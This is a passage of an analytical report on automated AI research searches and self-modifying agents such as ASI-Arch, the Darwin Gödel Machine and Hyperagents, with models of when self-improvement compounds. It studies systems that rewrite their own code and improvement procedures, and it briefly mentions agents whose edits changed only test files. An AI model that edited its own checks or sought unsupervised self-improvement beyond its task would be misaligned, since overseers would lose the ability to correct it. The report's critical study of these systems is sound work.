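Unlike most other searches, a search for training recipes can make its own later tests faster. If every test took 11% less time, as training did after Karpathy's 20 changes, the same budget would allow about 12% more tests, compared with about 1% more from AlphaEvolve's 1% saving. But the search would keep finding improvements at the same pace only if the share of successful tests fell by no more than about 11% over the same period.

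## Whether architectures found on small models hold up at larger scale

A laboratory can test thousands of architectures only if the models are small. The search is worthwhile only if the designs that perform best at that size also perform best at the size the laboratory will use. AmoebaNet-A remained competitive after researchers enlarged it, but language models are scaled up much more after the search, often by a factor of hundreds or thousands in training compute.

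### Testing in stages

Researchers usually check whether architectures hold up at larger scale by testing in stages. They train many candidates as small models, retrain the best as medium-sized ones, and train only a handful at a large size. For language models, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text takes about 100 times the compute. A laboratory could use the compute for one such run to test 100 small models instead.

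How well this works depends on how closely the small results predict the large ones. Suppose the scores at both sizes follow normal curves with a correlation of r. (For normal curves, r is almost the same as Spearman's rank coefficient, which the EcoNAS researchers used to compare proxy tasks.) If the search keeps the candidate with the best small score out of n, its expected quality at the large size is

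r × E(n)

standard deviations above the mean, where E(n) is the expected best of n random draws. For 1,000 candidates, E(n) is 3.24. If r is 0.5, only half of that advantage, 1.62, remains at the large size. Drawing 12 candidates at random and testing them all at the large size would do equally well, so the small tests save compute only if a large test takes more than about 83 times as much as a small one.

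Retesting the top candidates at the large size recovers much of the loss. The table compares two methods of choosing among 1,000 architectures. One keeps the architecture with the best small-scale score, and the other retests the top 20 at the large size and keeps the best of those. The table assumes that the large tests measure quality exactly, and its last column is approximate.

| Correlation r | Keep the best small score | Retest the top 20 |
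|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.24 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.9 |

With a correlation of 0.2, most of the gain comes from the large tests. Running them on 20 candidates picked at random would already give 1.9, and the thousand small tests add only 0.4.

The correlation can also fall during a search, either because the population fills with near-copies or because selection favours whatever helps small models in particular, as it did in some of the Lion searches.

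### Early searches for a better Transformer

Most language models use the Transformer, a hand-designed architecture from 2017. In *The Evolved Transformer* (2019), So, Liang and Le started a population from copies of it and evolved them on English–German translation, training promising candidates for longer. The winner matched the original large Transformer with 37.6% fewer parameters. In *Primer* (2021), So and colleagues searched over the basic operations that make up a Transformer. Most of the gain came from two small changes, one of which squares the output of a standard function. At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer needed a third of the Transformer's training compute to reach the same results on a set of language tasks, and its advantage grew with scale.

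The developers measured those savings themselves. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested many published modifications in one shared setting and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly minor changes or came from the codebase the researchers used for the tests, so a gain may depend on implementation details as well as model size.

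### Why gains can depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how the value of an improvement changes with compute. If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, and a new one needs C/f(C), then f(C) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half the compute. Earlier estimates usually treated f as a constant, but Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with C.

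They first changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the model keeps track of word order. Most of the individual gains were below 2. Together, the improvements they studied gave a gain of 7.9 over the LSTM, the main type of language model before the Transformer, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the individual gains. A search that tests improvements separately and multiplies the results could overestimate its progress in the same way.

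The researchers then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. Reverting four components of a modern Transformer to older versions raised the compute needed by about the same proportion at every size. But the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The researchers extended the fitted curves to a typical large compute budget of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold gain from switching to an early kind of Transformer. On a logarithmic scale, that is 72% of the progress the study could account for.

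This extrapolates a long way from very small models, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) analysed historical models instead of training new ones. It credited the Transformer with a gain of about 7, or roughly 20% of nine years' progress.

If the pattern holds, small tests should work reasonably well for adjustments to a familiar architecture, because the gain stays about the same as compute increases. Their results could be badly misleading for a new kind of architecture. Suppose a design halves the compute needed for a run of 10^20 operations, a gain of 2, and this gain grows by half with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^17 operations the gain would be 2/1.5³, or about 0.6, so the design would need 1.7 times as much compute as the existing one. A staged search would reject it in the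 first round. Repeating the small test wouldn't help, because the design is worse at that size.

Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of such designs but don't identify one. A search could guard against rejecting them by training each candidate at two or three small sizes and looking at the trend, but the same compute would then cover fewer candidates.

### 1,773 experiments in ASI-Arch

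The largest published test of staged search with language models is ASI-Arch, which Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. It searches for better forms of linear attention. An ordinary Transformer compares each token with all earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention summarises the earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length.

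The search started from DeltaNet, a human-designed linear-attention architecture. For each new design, the system picks a parent at random from the ten best so far and shows a language model four others from the top 50. The model also receives lessons that another model extracted from nearly 100 research papers. It writes the new architecture as code, and if training fails, it must use the error log to fix the code. A further model analyses the results for use in later rounds. The fitness score gives equal weight to training loss (prediction error), benchmark results and a language model's rating of the design.

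| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Designs tested | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | about 10,000 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | about 400 | about 10,000 |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | not stated |

The first version of the paper, from July 2025, reports training the five finalists at 340 million parameters. A revised version, with the more modest title *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, reports the 1.3-billion-parameter test. The first version lists 106 successful designs and the revised one lists 105.

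The first stage was not very selective. Of the 1,773 small models, 1,350 beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks. The researchers then removed designs that were too complex or too large before the second stage, where each test took about 25 GPU-hours, compared with 6 in the first.

The revised paper lists results at both sizes for 100 of the successful designs. The 20 with the best benchmark scores at 20 million parameters average 43.38% at 340 million, compared with 43.45% for all 100. Among these designs, a high benchmark score on the small model did not predict an above-average score on the larger one.

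Training loss at the small size was a better predictor of performance at the larger size. The 20 designs with the lowest loss at the small size averaged a loss of 3.422 at the larger size, compared with 3.447 for the 20 with the highest. That difference is nearly as large as the one between DeltaNet and its human-designed successor, Gated DeltaNet.

The benchmark scores may have failed because the small tests were noisy. Each test used 500 questions from each of seven benchmarks, so the choice of questions alone gives the average score a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, though some of this noise cancels when designs answer the same questions. All 100 designs had also passed both stages, and the correlation was probably higher among the full 1,773, which include many failures.

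### What the count of discoveries measures

Liu, Nan and colleagues claim to have established the "first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery itself". They base this on a plot in which the number of successful architectures found rises almost linearly with GPU-hours. They conclude that computing power can now drive research progress that used to depend on people.

The plot counts every design that beats a fixed standard equally, regardless of the margin. At 340 million parameters, one listed design beats Gated DeltaNet by 0.27 points and another by 2.48, and each adds one to the total. Some designs also share a name and are similar to each other. The total could therefore double without the best architecture improving.

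The number of successes can also grow linearly with compute without any learning. About 6% of the candidates succeeded, or one success for every 190 GPU-hours. If each random draw had a 6% chance of beating DeltaNet, random search would produce the same line, while its best result would improve more and more slowly. The paper has no random-search or repeated-sampling curve for comparison.

The revised paper tracks the best fitness score, out of 3, in two shorter runs that each tested 120 designs.

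| Designs tested | Best score, papers chosen by people | Best score, papers chosen by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 40 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 60 | 2.35 | 2.45 |
| 80 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| 100 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| 120 | 2.52 | 2.55 |

Both runs have the long flat stretches typical of single searches. The runs are too short to show how returns change over 1,773 designs, and a third of the score is a language model's rating.

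The straight line shows that ASI-Arch kept finding designs above the threshold at a steady rate, so it hadn't run out of them after 20,000 GPU-hours. But the threshold stayed fixed while later designs started from better parents, so the count should have accelerated if each round had made the next more productive.

### The 0.97-point gain

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general system from largely the same group in Shanghai. Its best-known result is an architecture that beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 points, while Mamba2, a leading human design, beat it by 0.34. Press reports disagree about which system produced this architecture. New Atlas (*Self-improving AI model has people talking*) credits ASI-Evolve, while the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ самостоятельно разработал 105 архитектур нейросетей*) credits ASI-Arch.

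Both papers report the figure and appear to describe the same experiment, since both have 1,773 rounds and the same table of results. The architecture came from the search first published as ASI-Arch. The 1.3-billion-parameter models were trained on 15 billion tokens of text according to the ASI-Arch paper, but 100 billion according to Xu and colleagues.

The next table gives each design's lead over DeltaNet in percentage points. The first two result columns use the same eight benchmarks, and the last uses six that the search did not use.

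| Design | 340 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters | 1.3 billion, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathGateFusionNet | 1.97 | 0.86 | −0.11 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 1.80 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 1.75 | 1.52 | 0.25 |
| HierGateNet | 1.70 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 1.64 | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| Mamba2 (human design) | 1.30 | 0.71 | −0.13 |
| Gated DeltaNet (human design) | 0.78 | −0.67 | −0.46 |

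On the familiar benchmarks, the five discovered designs led DeltaNet by an average of 1.77 points at 340 million parameters and 0.77 at 1.3 billion. At the larger size, their average lead was 0.29 points on the new benchmarks and 0.56 across all 14. FusionGatedFIRNet, the design behind the 0.97 figure, kept most of its lead on the familiar benchmarks but was only 0.25 points ahead on the new ones. It was also the best of the five, so luck probably helped it.

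Among the human designs, Gated DeltaNet was ahead of DeltaNet at the smaller size and behind it at the larger one. Nearly all of that reversal comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Without it, the two designs are within about 0.2 points of each other at both sizes. One benchmark can move the average this much, so the comparison is too noisy to support the claim that the AI's gain was nearly three times the human one.

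The finalists also train more slowly, according to the ASI-Arch paper. Comparing models trained on the same number of tokens does not account for their slower training, because a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute could train a faster design on more text.

There is some evidence that the ideas are useful beyond DeltaNet. When Liu, Nan and colleagues applied them to three other architectures at 340 million parameters, average scores rose by 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points. GLA, the weakest of the three, gained the most.

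### Searching for data and learning algorithms

Xu and colleagues also used ASI-Evolve to look for better ways to clean training text. The search scored cleaning rules without training any models. A language model proposed the rules and applied them to 500 sample documents, and the system then scored 50 pairs of original and cleaned documents from 1 to 10. The researchers used the best rules to clean a large collection of academic web text and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of it.

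The model's average over 18 benchmarks rose from 40.17 to 44.13, so in this case a proxy that took very little compute led to a real gain at a fairly large size. But four multiple-choice benchmarks accounted for 88% of the increase, and the other 14 rose by an average of only 0.6 points. With the original text, the model had scored little better than chance on those four. Perhaps the cleaned text made it able to handle multiple-choice questions at all, in which case the average overstates its gain in knowledge.

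The third search was for reinforcement-learning algorithms that improve a language model's reasoning. It began with GRPO, a widely used human-designed method. Over 300 rounds, ten algorithms beat GRPO on a model with 4 billion parameters. On a model with 14 billion parameters, three of these algorithms brought statistically significant improvements in every subject tested.

The best algorithm raised accuracy on one mathematics competition from 67.5% to 80%. All the scores on that test are multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 questions, so the gain would be five more correct answers. On a larger set of olympiad problems, the same algorithm scored 50.96% and GRPO scored 45.92%. It is encouraging that a third of the small-scale winners held up, though the larger model was only three and a half times the size of the smaller one.

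People contributed a good deal to these searches by choosing the starting points, the benchmarks and the research papers that the system drew on. According to New Atlas, Xu Weixian, the project's lead author, told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr that "the initial experimental purpose and core ideas are always proposed by humans". The system's records of where its architectures came from are consistent with this. Xu and colleagues classify only 6.6% of the 105 successful architectures as novel, while 44.8% built on the system's own experience and nearly all the rest on the human literature.

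### Fewer tests on larger models

A search can also reduce the risk of poor transfer by testing fewer candidates at a larger size. Liu, An and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, using 16 GPT-6 Astra agents. Each agent had a profile from a different scientific field, such as dynamical systems. The agents shared their results but kept their notes private. After each agent had taken one turn, the researchers used a formula to pick the next one, favouring agents whose recent designs had improved on the best so far while still giving the others a chance.

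The search was limited to 80 proposals, each for a model with about 150 million parameters trained on up to roughly 15 billion tokens. One test at that scale takes about 110 times as much compute as a small ASI-Arch test. If all 80 proposals had reached training, the search would have used about five times as much training compute as ASI-Arch's whole first stage.

The comparison also set stricter limits on training compute and time. Every design was trained with the same total number of floating-point operations, so designs that needed more operations per token were trained on less text. The system rejected any design whose training steps took at least 1.2 times as long as those of the baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2.

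Liu, An and colleagues then trained the best design at 1.3 billion parameters, using nearly 60 times the compute of the search's tests. It beat the baseline in every category measured, including language modelling, common-sense reasoning and finding information in long texts. The corresponding increase for ASI-Arch was nearly 1,000-fold, even by its own lower token count. The smaller increase may have helped the gain carry over, but the researchers scaled up only their best design, so we don't know how many of the others would have held up.

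## Search systems that rewrite or retrain themselves

An architecture that keeps its advantage at larger scale saves compute, but it improves the next search only if that search uses it. In some systems, what the search finds changes the search itself. An agent can edit its own code, a search can rewrite the rule that picks parents, or a system can train its language model on the programs it has discovered. These systems are a good place to look for evidence that gains from search compound, though most of the measurements come from coding, grading and mathematics, not from training language models.

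### An agent that edits its own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. Its system, the DGM, starts from a single coding agent made up of a language model and a scaffold (the prompts, tools and workflow around the model). The first scaffold has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent can rewrite its scaffold, but the model's weights never change.

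Each iteration produces one new agent.

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

   1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

   where a is the share of test tasks it solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
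3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces the child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on the harder of the two benchmarks the best agents attempt another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The formula favours good agents that the search has not yet explored much. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no working children gets a weight of 0.5. With nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of an agent that solves 20% of its tasks and has none.

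In aging evolution, the mutations stay equally crude throughout the search. In the DGM, the agent that solves the test tasks also edits its own code, so an agent that gets better at coding should make better edits. Zhang, Hu and colleagues state this as a key assumption.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) ran for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best human-designed, open-source agent checked by the benchmark's organisers scored 51.0% on the same tasks. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark, as one would expect when a search keeps the highest of many noisy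 scores.

The improvements were practical. The agent learned to view selected lines instead of whole files, and to replace a piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. It also began to retry when its first attempt changed only test files, and to produce several solutions and have a model choose among them.

### How much self-modification added

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions of the DGM with one part removed or changed. In one, the starting agent makes every edit, so the search still finds better coding agents but never uses them as editors. Another has no archive and always edits the latest working agent. A greedy version always edits the best agent so far, as the earlier system SICA does.

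| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The search with an editor that never improved still achieved 19 of the full DGM's 30-point gain on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24-point gain on Polyglot. Ordinary search accounts for about 60% of the DGM's gain. Self-modification may account for the rest, but the runs compared did not cost the same. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and $22,000, while a run with the fixed editor or without the archive cost about $10,000. For the price of one full run, the researchers could have run the fixed-editor version twice and kept the better result.

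Testing probably accounted for much of the cost, since evaluating one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350. The full DGM may have cost more partly because more of its child agents qualified for the longer tests. About 51% of all its child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. This difference is more direct evidence than the benchmark scores that the agents became better at editing. However, the share was also only 32.5% in the version without an archive, even though its agents edited themselves. Self-modification seems to help only when the search can return to an earlier agent after a bad edit.

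On SWE-bench, the DGM gained an average of about 0.4 points per iteration. Zhang, Hu and colleagues plot the best score over time but don't give separate figures for early and late gains. They report that the version with a fixed editor improved early and then tapered off, while the full system kept improving. That suggests self-modification delayed the plateau, but it doesn't show that each round made the next one more productive. They leave open whether the system would keep improving in a longer run.

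The results on other models and tasks were mixed. The agent that was evolved on SWE-bench with one version of Claude scored 59.5% with a newer version, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that was evolved on Polyglot. But when the researchers ran the Polyglot agent with two other models, it beat the starting agent by only 1.3 and 1.2 points.

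Replacing the model could also raise scores more than evolving the scaffold. On Polyglot, the starting agent scored 35.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without any search. The evolved agent scored 30.7% with o3-mini, the model used to test it during the search. The DGM could not improve the model itself, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues left that to future work because training a model takes so much compute.

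### Whether a good agent has good descendants

The DGM favors high-scoring parents on the assumption that a good coder will also make good edits. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) questions this assumption, reporting a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement, or "metaproductivity". A mediocre agent may have better descendants than a high-scoring one. In the line that led to the DGM's best SWE-bench agent, two agents scored below their parents.

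The Huxley-Gödel Machine, or HGM, therefore judges a potential parent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, explain the calculation. If the members of a clade have solved S tasks and failed F in total, its estimated success rate is

(1 + S) / (2 + S + F).

For each agent, the program draws a random number from a distribution centred on this rate, and it edits the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when an agent has few results, so the program sometimes picks a new agent even if its estimate is low.

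Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solved 20 of 90, while agent B solved 4 of 10 and its descendants solved 50 of 90. The DGM would be more likely to select A if both had the same number of working children. The HGM would be much more likely to select B, because the estimated success rate of B's clade (B and its descendants) is 54%, compared with 26% for A's.

According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a program that knew each clade's true value could simulate the original Gödel machine. A real search has to estimate that value by producing and testing descendants, which takes compute. The estimate is also based on past results, so it can be misleading once a line of agents has used up its easy improvements.

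Because of the mismatch, a rising benchmark score doesn't establish that improvements are compounding. The agents may be getting better at the benchmark without getting better at improving themselves.

### Why scores can accelerate without a better improver

Liu, Liu and colleagues extended the HGM by giving the editor more evidence. The DGM and HGM base each edit on one attempt at one task. The new system, MGM, can also compare the same agent's attempts at two tasks to find a recurring weakness, or two agents' attempts at the same task to find what the better one did differently. With a Qwen model of 35 billion parameters, MGM raised the score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold.

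Their simplified model of the process also helps explain the shape of such curves. An agent has L parts, of which d are faulty, and each task needs k of the parts to work. The chance of solving a task is then about

((L − d) / L)^k.

If each task needs five of a system's 20 parts, reducing the number of faulty parts from ten to nine raises the score from 3.1% to 5.0%. Reducing it from two to one raises the score from 59% to 77%. Repairing one part adds nearly ten times as much to the score late in the search as early on, even though the editor has not improved. Scores could therefore accelerate because tasks combine several skills.

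Another part of the model has the opposite effect. When an agent fails a task, the editor has to guess which of the parts involved is faulty. As faults become rarer, fewer of those parts are faulty, so a guess is less likely to be right and repairs take more attempts. The shape of the curve depends on which effect is stronger, so it is poor evidence about the editor. Liu, Liu and colleagues used this model to simulate the advantage of comparing attempts, but the size of the benefit to each edit was an input to the simulation, so the real benchmarks are a better test of that benefit.

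MGM's agents also did well with a different model, reaching 96.9% on Polyglot with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Measuring the scaffold's contribution would require subtracting the score that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets with the starting scaffold. A score of 93% also leaves little room for any further acceleration to show on this benchmark.

### Testing the improver by itself

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and other researchers from Meta and universities (2026) test more directly whether a search can produce a better improver. They point out that the DGM's instructions for diagnosing failures never change, so part of its improvement process is fixed. The DGM also relies on being tested on coding, the same skill it needs to modify itself. An agent that got better at writing poetry, for example, would not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

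Their system, DGM-H, combines two agents in one program. The task agent performs the tasks used to score the program, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own instructions. The researchers ran it for 100 iterations on two tasks at once, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They repeated each experiment five times and report medians.

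DGM-H reached an accuracy of 0.71 on paper review. Accuracy stayed at zero both when the original meta agent made all the edits and when the system had no archive. The zero overstates how bad the starting agent was, because the test marked all its answers wrong for their format. A version of the DGM that people had adapted to each task reached 0.59, which was not statistically significantly different from 0.71. On Polyglot, DGM-H improved about as much as the original DGM, so making the whole improvement process editable brought no clear extra gain in coding.

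The researchers then moved agents from these runs to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent, let it generate up to 50 new task agents, and measured how much better the best of these was than the first. Because the meta agent could not change during the test, the result reflects what it had learned in the earlier runs.

| Meta agent | First task agent | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
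|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Original | From earlier runs | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| From earlier runs | Original | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| From earlier runs | From earlier runs | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. In the earlier runs, some meta agents had built tools to track scores and a memory to store lessons. One meta agent noted that an edit meant to make paper reviews less harsh had made the reviewing agent too lenient, so it accepted 94% of papers. Records like this help on any task, which may be why the skill carried over. Agents from the hand-adapted DGM gained nothing on the new task.

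This is strong evidence that a search can produce a better improver, but the size of the gain is misleading. The original task agent also scored zero on grading, again because of its answer format, so part of the 0.62 comes from fixing the format. The original meta agent usually failed to make that fix in 50 attempts. For comparison, ProofAutoGrader, a grading program designed by people, scored 0.67.

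A second experiment comes close to the compounding test described at the start of this report, which compares two new searches with equal budgets when only one inherits earlier findings. This time the meta agents could keep changing, and each search ran for 200 iterations. Searches that started with agents from the earlier runs reached 0.64, and searches that started from scratch reached 0.61. The difference was not statistically significant, but with five runs per method the researchers could easily have missed a modest advantage.

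The inherited meta agent therefore gave the search a fast start but made little difference to the final result. With a frozen meta agent, the transferred system had already gained 0.63 after 50 iterations. A search four times as long, with self-modification switched on, ended only about 0.01 higher. Counting the 100 iterations of the earlier runs, the inherited agents needed 150 iterations to reach 0.63, not much less than the 200 that the fresh searches took to reach 0.61. The earlier runs would be more worthwhile if the same meta agent sped up many later searches.

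Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that the small difference is meaningful because improvements become harder at high scores. This reasonably explains the plateau, but it also means that a better improver did not overcome the growing difficulty here. When they combined ProofAutoGrader with an inherited meta agent, 200 more iterations raised the grader's accuracy on the full grading benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601. They write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The language models, tasks and scoring method stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

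### A search that rewrites its selection rule

EvoX uses a language model to rewrite its selection rule whenever progress stalls, while the main hyperagent experiments left that rule unchanged. In the 2017 image-classifier searches, researchers freed stuck populations by raising the number of mutations by hand. EvoX makes that kind of intervention automatically, and it can write a new rule instead of adjusting one number.

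Liu, Agarwal and colleagues report that EvoX beat rival systems on nearly all the mathematical and systems problems they tested, while Oved and colleagues found that EvoX's rank depended on the budget. Neither result isolates the benefit of rewriting the rule. Comparing EvoX with a copy that keeps its first rule throughout, on the same budget, would do so.

Evolving the selection rule probably has a limited effect on compounding. A better rule makes better use of the programs already found, but the same language model writes the new programs, and a fixed procedure decides when to write a new rule. EvoX also starts each search with random selection, so it would have to relearn any lessons about selection on the next problem. A direct test would compare how much compute a search needs to reach the same score when it starts with a rule evolved on a different problem and when it starts with random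 selection. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report preliminary results suggesting that hyperagents could also rewrite their selection rule, which would let such lessons carry over between tasks with the rest of the program.

### Training the model on its own discoveries

The systems described so far keep the language model's weights fixed, so its knowledge and tendencies limit what they can propose. Three others, EvoTune, TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve, train the model as they search. Beck and colleagues describe EvoTune as using reinforcement learning to update the model with solutions from an evolutionary search. TTT-Discover trains the model on its own attempts while it works on a problem.

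Hill Sampling came very close to the best scores of systems that retrain themselves, without training its model during the search. It narrowly beat ThetaEvolve's circle-packing record. On the Erdős problem, TTT-Discover used a model with 120 billion parameters and finished slightly ahead of Hill Sampling. Switching Hill Sampling to a different frozen model, with 20 billion parameters, closed about 70% of that gap.

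These comparisons don't show how much training added, because the systems differ in their models, prompts and budgets. A fair test would run the same model with and without training at equal compute. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. A system that trains on everything it writes therefore uses about four times as much compute per proposal as a frozen model, if scoring the proposals takes little compute. On circle packing, Xing and colleagues' formula implies that repeated sampling with four times as many calls would halve the remaining gap to the best known result. Training would have to close more than half of that gap to be worthwhile on such a task.

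The extra computation for training matters much less when each proposal takes hours to score. Training could then be worthwhile even if it only slightly reduced the number of proposals needed. Scoring is often this slow in searches for neural architectures and training recipes, so the circle-packing results may understate how much training could help there.

Beck and colleagues compared the same models with and without training, and found that training with evolution strategies raised the average score but not the best one. Ordinary reinforcement learning may have the same weakness, because it too rewards a high average. Some newer methods instead reward the model for the best of several attempts, and TTT-Discover gives extra weight to the best results. The negative result for evolution strategies therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from other training methods.

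Gains compound only if the training also helps with later problems. A model that has learned general ways to improve programs would start the next search with an advantage, as the inherited meta agents did in grading, but one that has learned only how to pack 26 circles would need the full training again for each new problem. Researchers could test for this advantage by giving the trained model and the original the same unfamiliar problem and the same amount of compute.

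## What the cost curves imply for compounding self-improvement

A search that improves its own code or its own language model will keep speeding up only if its gains outpace the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Economists have models in which past research makes new research more productive while the easiest discoveries run out. These models have only a few parameters, which researchers have begun to estimate for AI.

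### The condition for acceleration

Let C stand for the hardware that a laboratory uses for AI research, and A for the efficiency of its software. If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work, so the effective compute is A × C. Suppose that A grows at the proportional rate

growth rate of A = k(AC)^λ A^(−β),

where k is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to more search effort. With λ = 0.5, four times as much effective compute doubles the growth rate. This exponent is usually below 1 because parallel efforts partly duplicate each other. The exponent β describes how fast improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

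With the hardware fixed, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, each doubling raises the growth rate by 15%, so progress accelerates. If β is 0.5 instead, the growth rate stays constant. If β is 0.7, each doubling cuts the growth rate by 13%, so progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Acceleration therefore requires λ/β > 1. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) interprets a ratio of this kind as a return to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

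Feedback can speed up software progress considerably even below that threshold. If the hardware keeps growing and λ is smaller than β, software efficiency eventually grows λ/(β − λ) times as fast as the hardware. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.6, the two grow at the same rate, so software efficiency grows twice as fast as it would without feedback from better software. Its growth would still slow if the hardware stopped growing.

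### Why one flattening curve doesn't settle it

A best-so-far curve describes one search, usually with a fixed language model and search space, while β describes the whole research effort, which includes finding new search spaces and building better models. Either of these can start a new curve, so a flattening curve does not by itself show that β is larger than λ.

In the experiments described earlier, both reformulating the problem and using a better model led to larger gains. When people reformulated the uncertainty inequality, the same $20 budget produced about twenty times the previous improvement. In the nanoGPT speedrun, Claude Fable 5 saved more than twice as many training steps on its first day as Claude Opus 4.8. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a better model to a taller robot that can start again on the same tree.

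A series of new curves doesn't guarantee acceleration either. If each new curve requires twice the compute of the last for the same proportional gain, overall progress slows even though gains resume after each plateau.

### Reinvesting a 1% saving

AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. As calculated earlier, 69 successive cuts of that size would halve training compute, doubling the laboratory's effective compute. If the laboratory uses the saved compute for more search, the later cuts should come faster.

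The size of the speedup depends on λ, the exponent relating a search's output to its compute. This example assumes that λ is 0.3. The first saving gives the laboratory about 1% more effective compute, which multiplies the search's output by 1.01^0.3, or about 1.003. The next saving is then about 1.003% instead of 1%, before allowing for any increase in difficulty.

The table gives the number of rounds each doubling of effective compute would take under this assumption. All rounds last equally long, and the hardware stays the same.

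| Growth in difficulty | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0) | 62 | 51 | 41 |
| β = 0.3 | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| β = 0.5 | 74 | 85 | 98 |

Even if improvements never got harder to find, reinvestment would shorten the first doubling only from 69 rounds to 62. The speedup becomes noticeable after several doublings. A modest increase in difficulty cancels the speedup, and a larger one turns it into a slowdown. A short record of successful searches would look much the same whether difficulty stayed constant, rose modestly, or rose more sharply.

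Small savings can still compound into a large one if enough people look for them. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements made the nanoGPT speedrun 33 times as fast, so each cut the time by about 4% on average. METR estimates that each 1% improvement takes $2,500 of human work. At that rate, halving the time again would cost about $170,000.

That estimate has held roughly steady, which suggests a β close to zero. But the participants' hours leave out the work of discovering the ideas they took from other research, so the speedrun probably understates how much harder improvements have become.

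### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers can't observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate the ratio from past growth. If software efficiency has grown at a steady rate while research effort also grew steadily, the extra effort must have just offset the extra difficulty. In that case,

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

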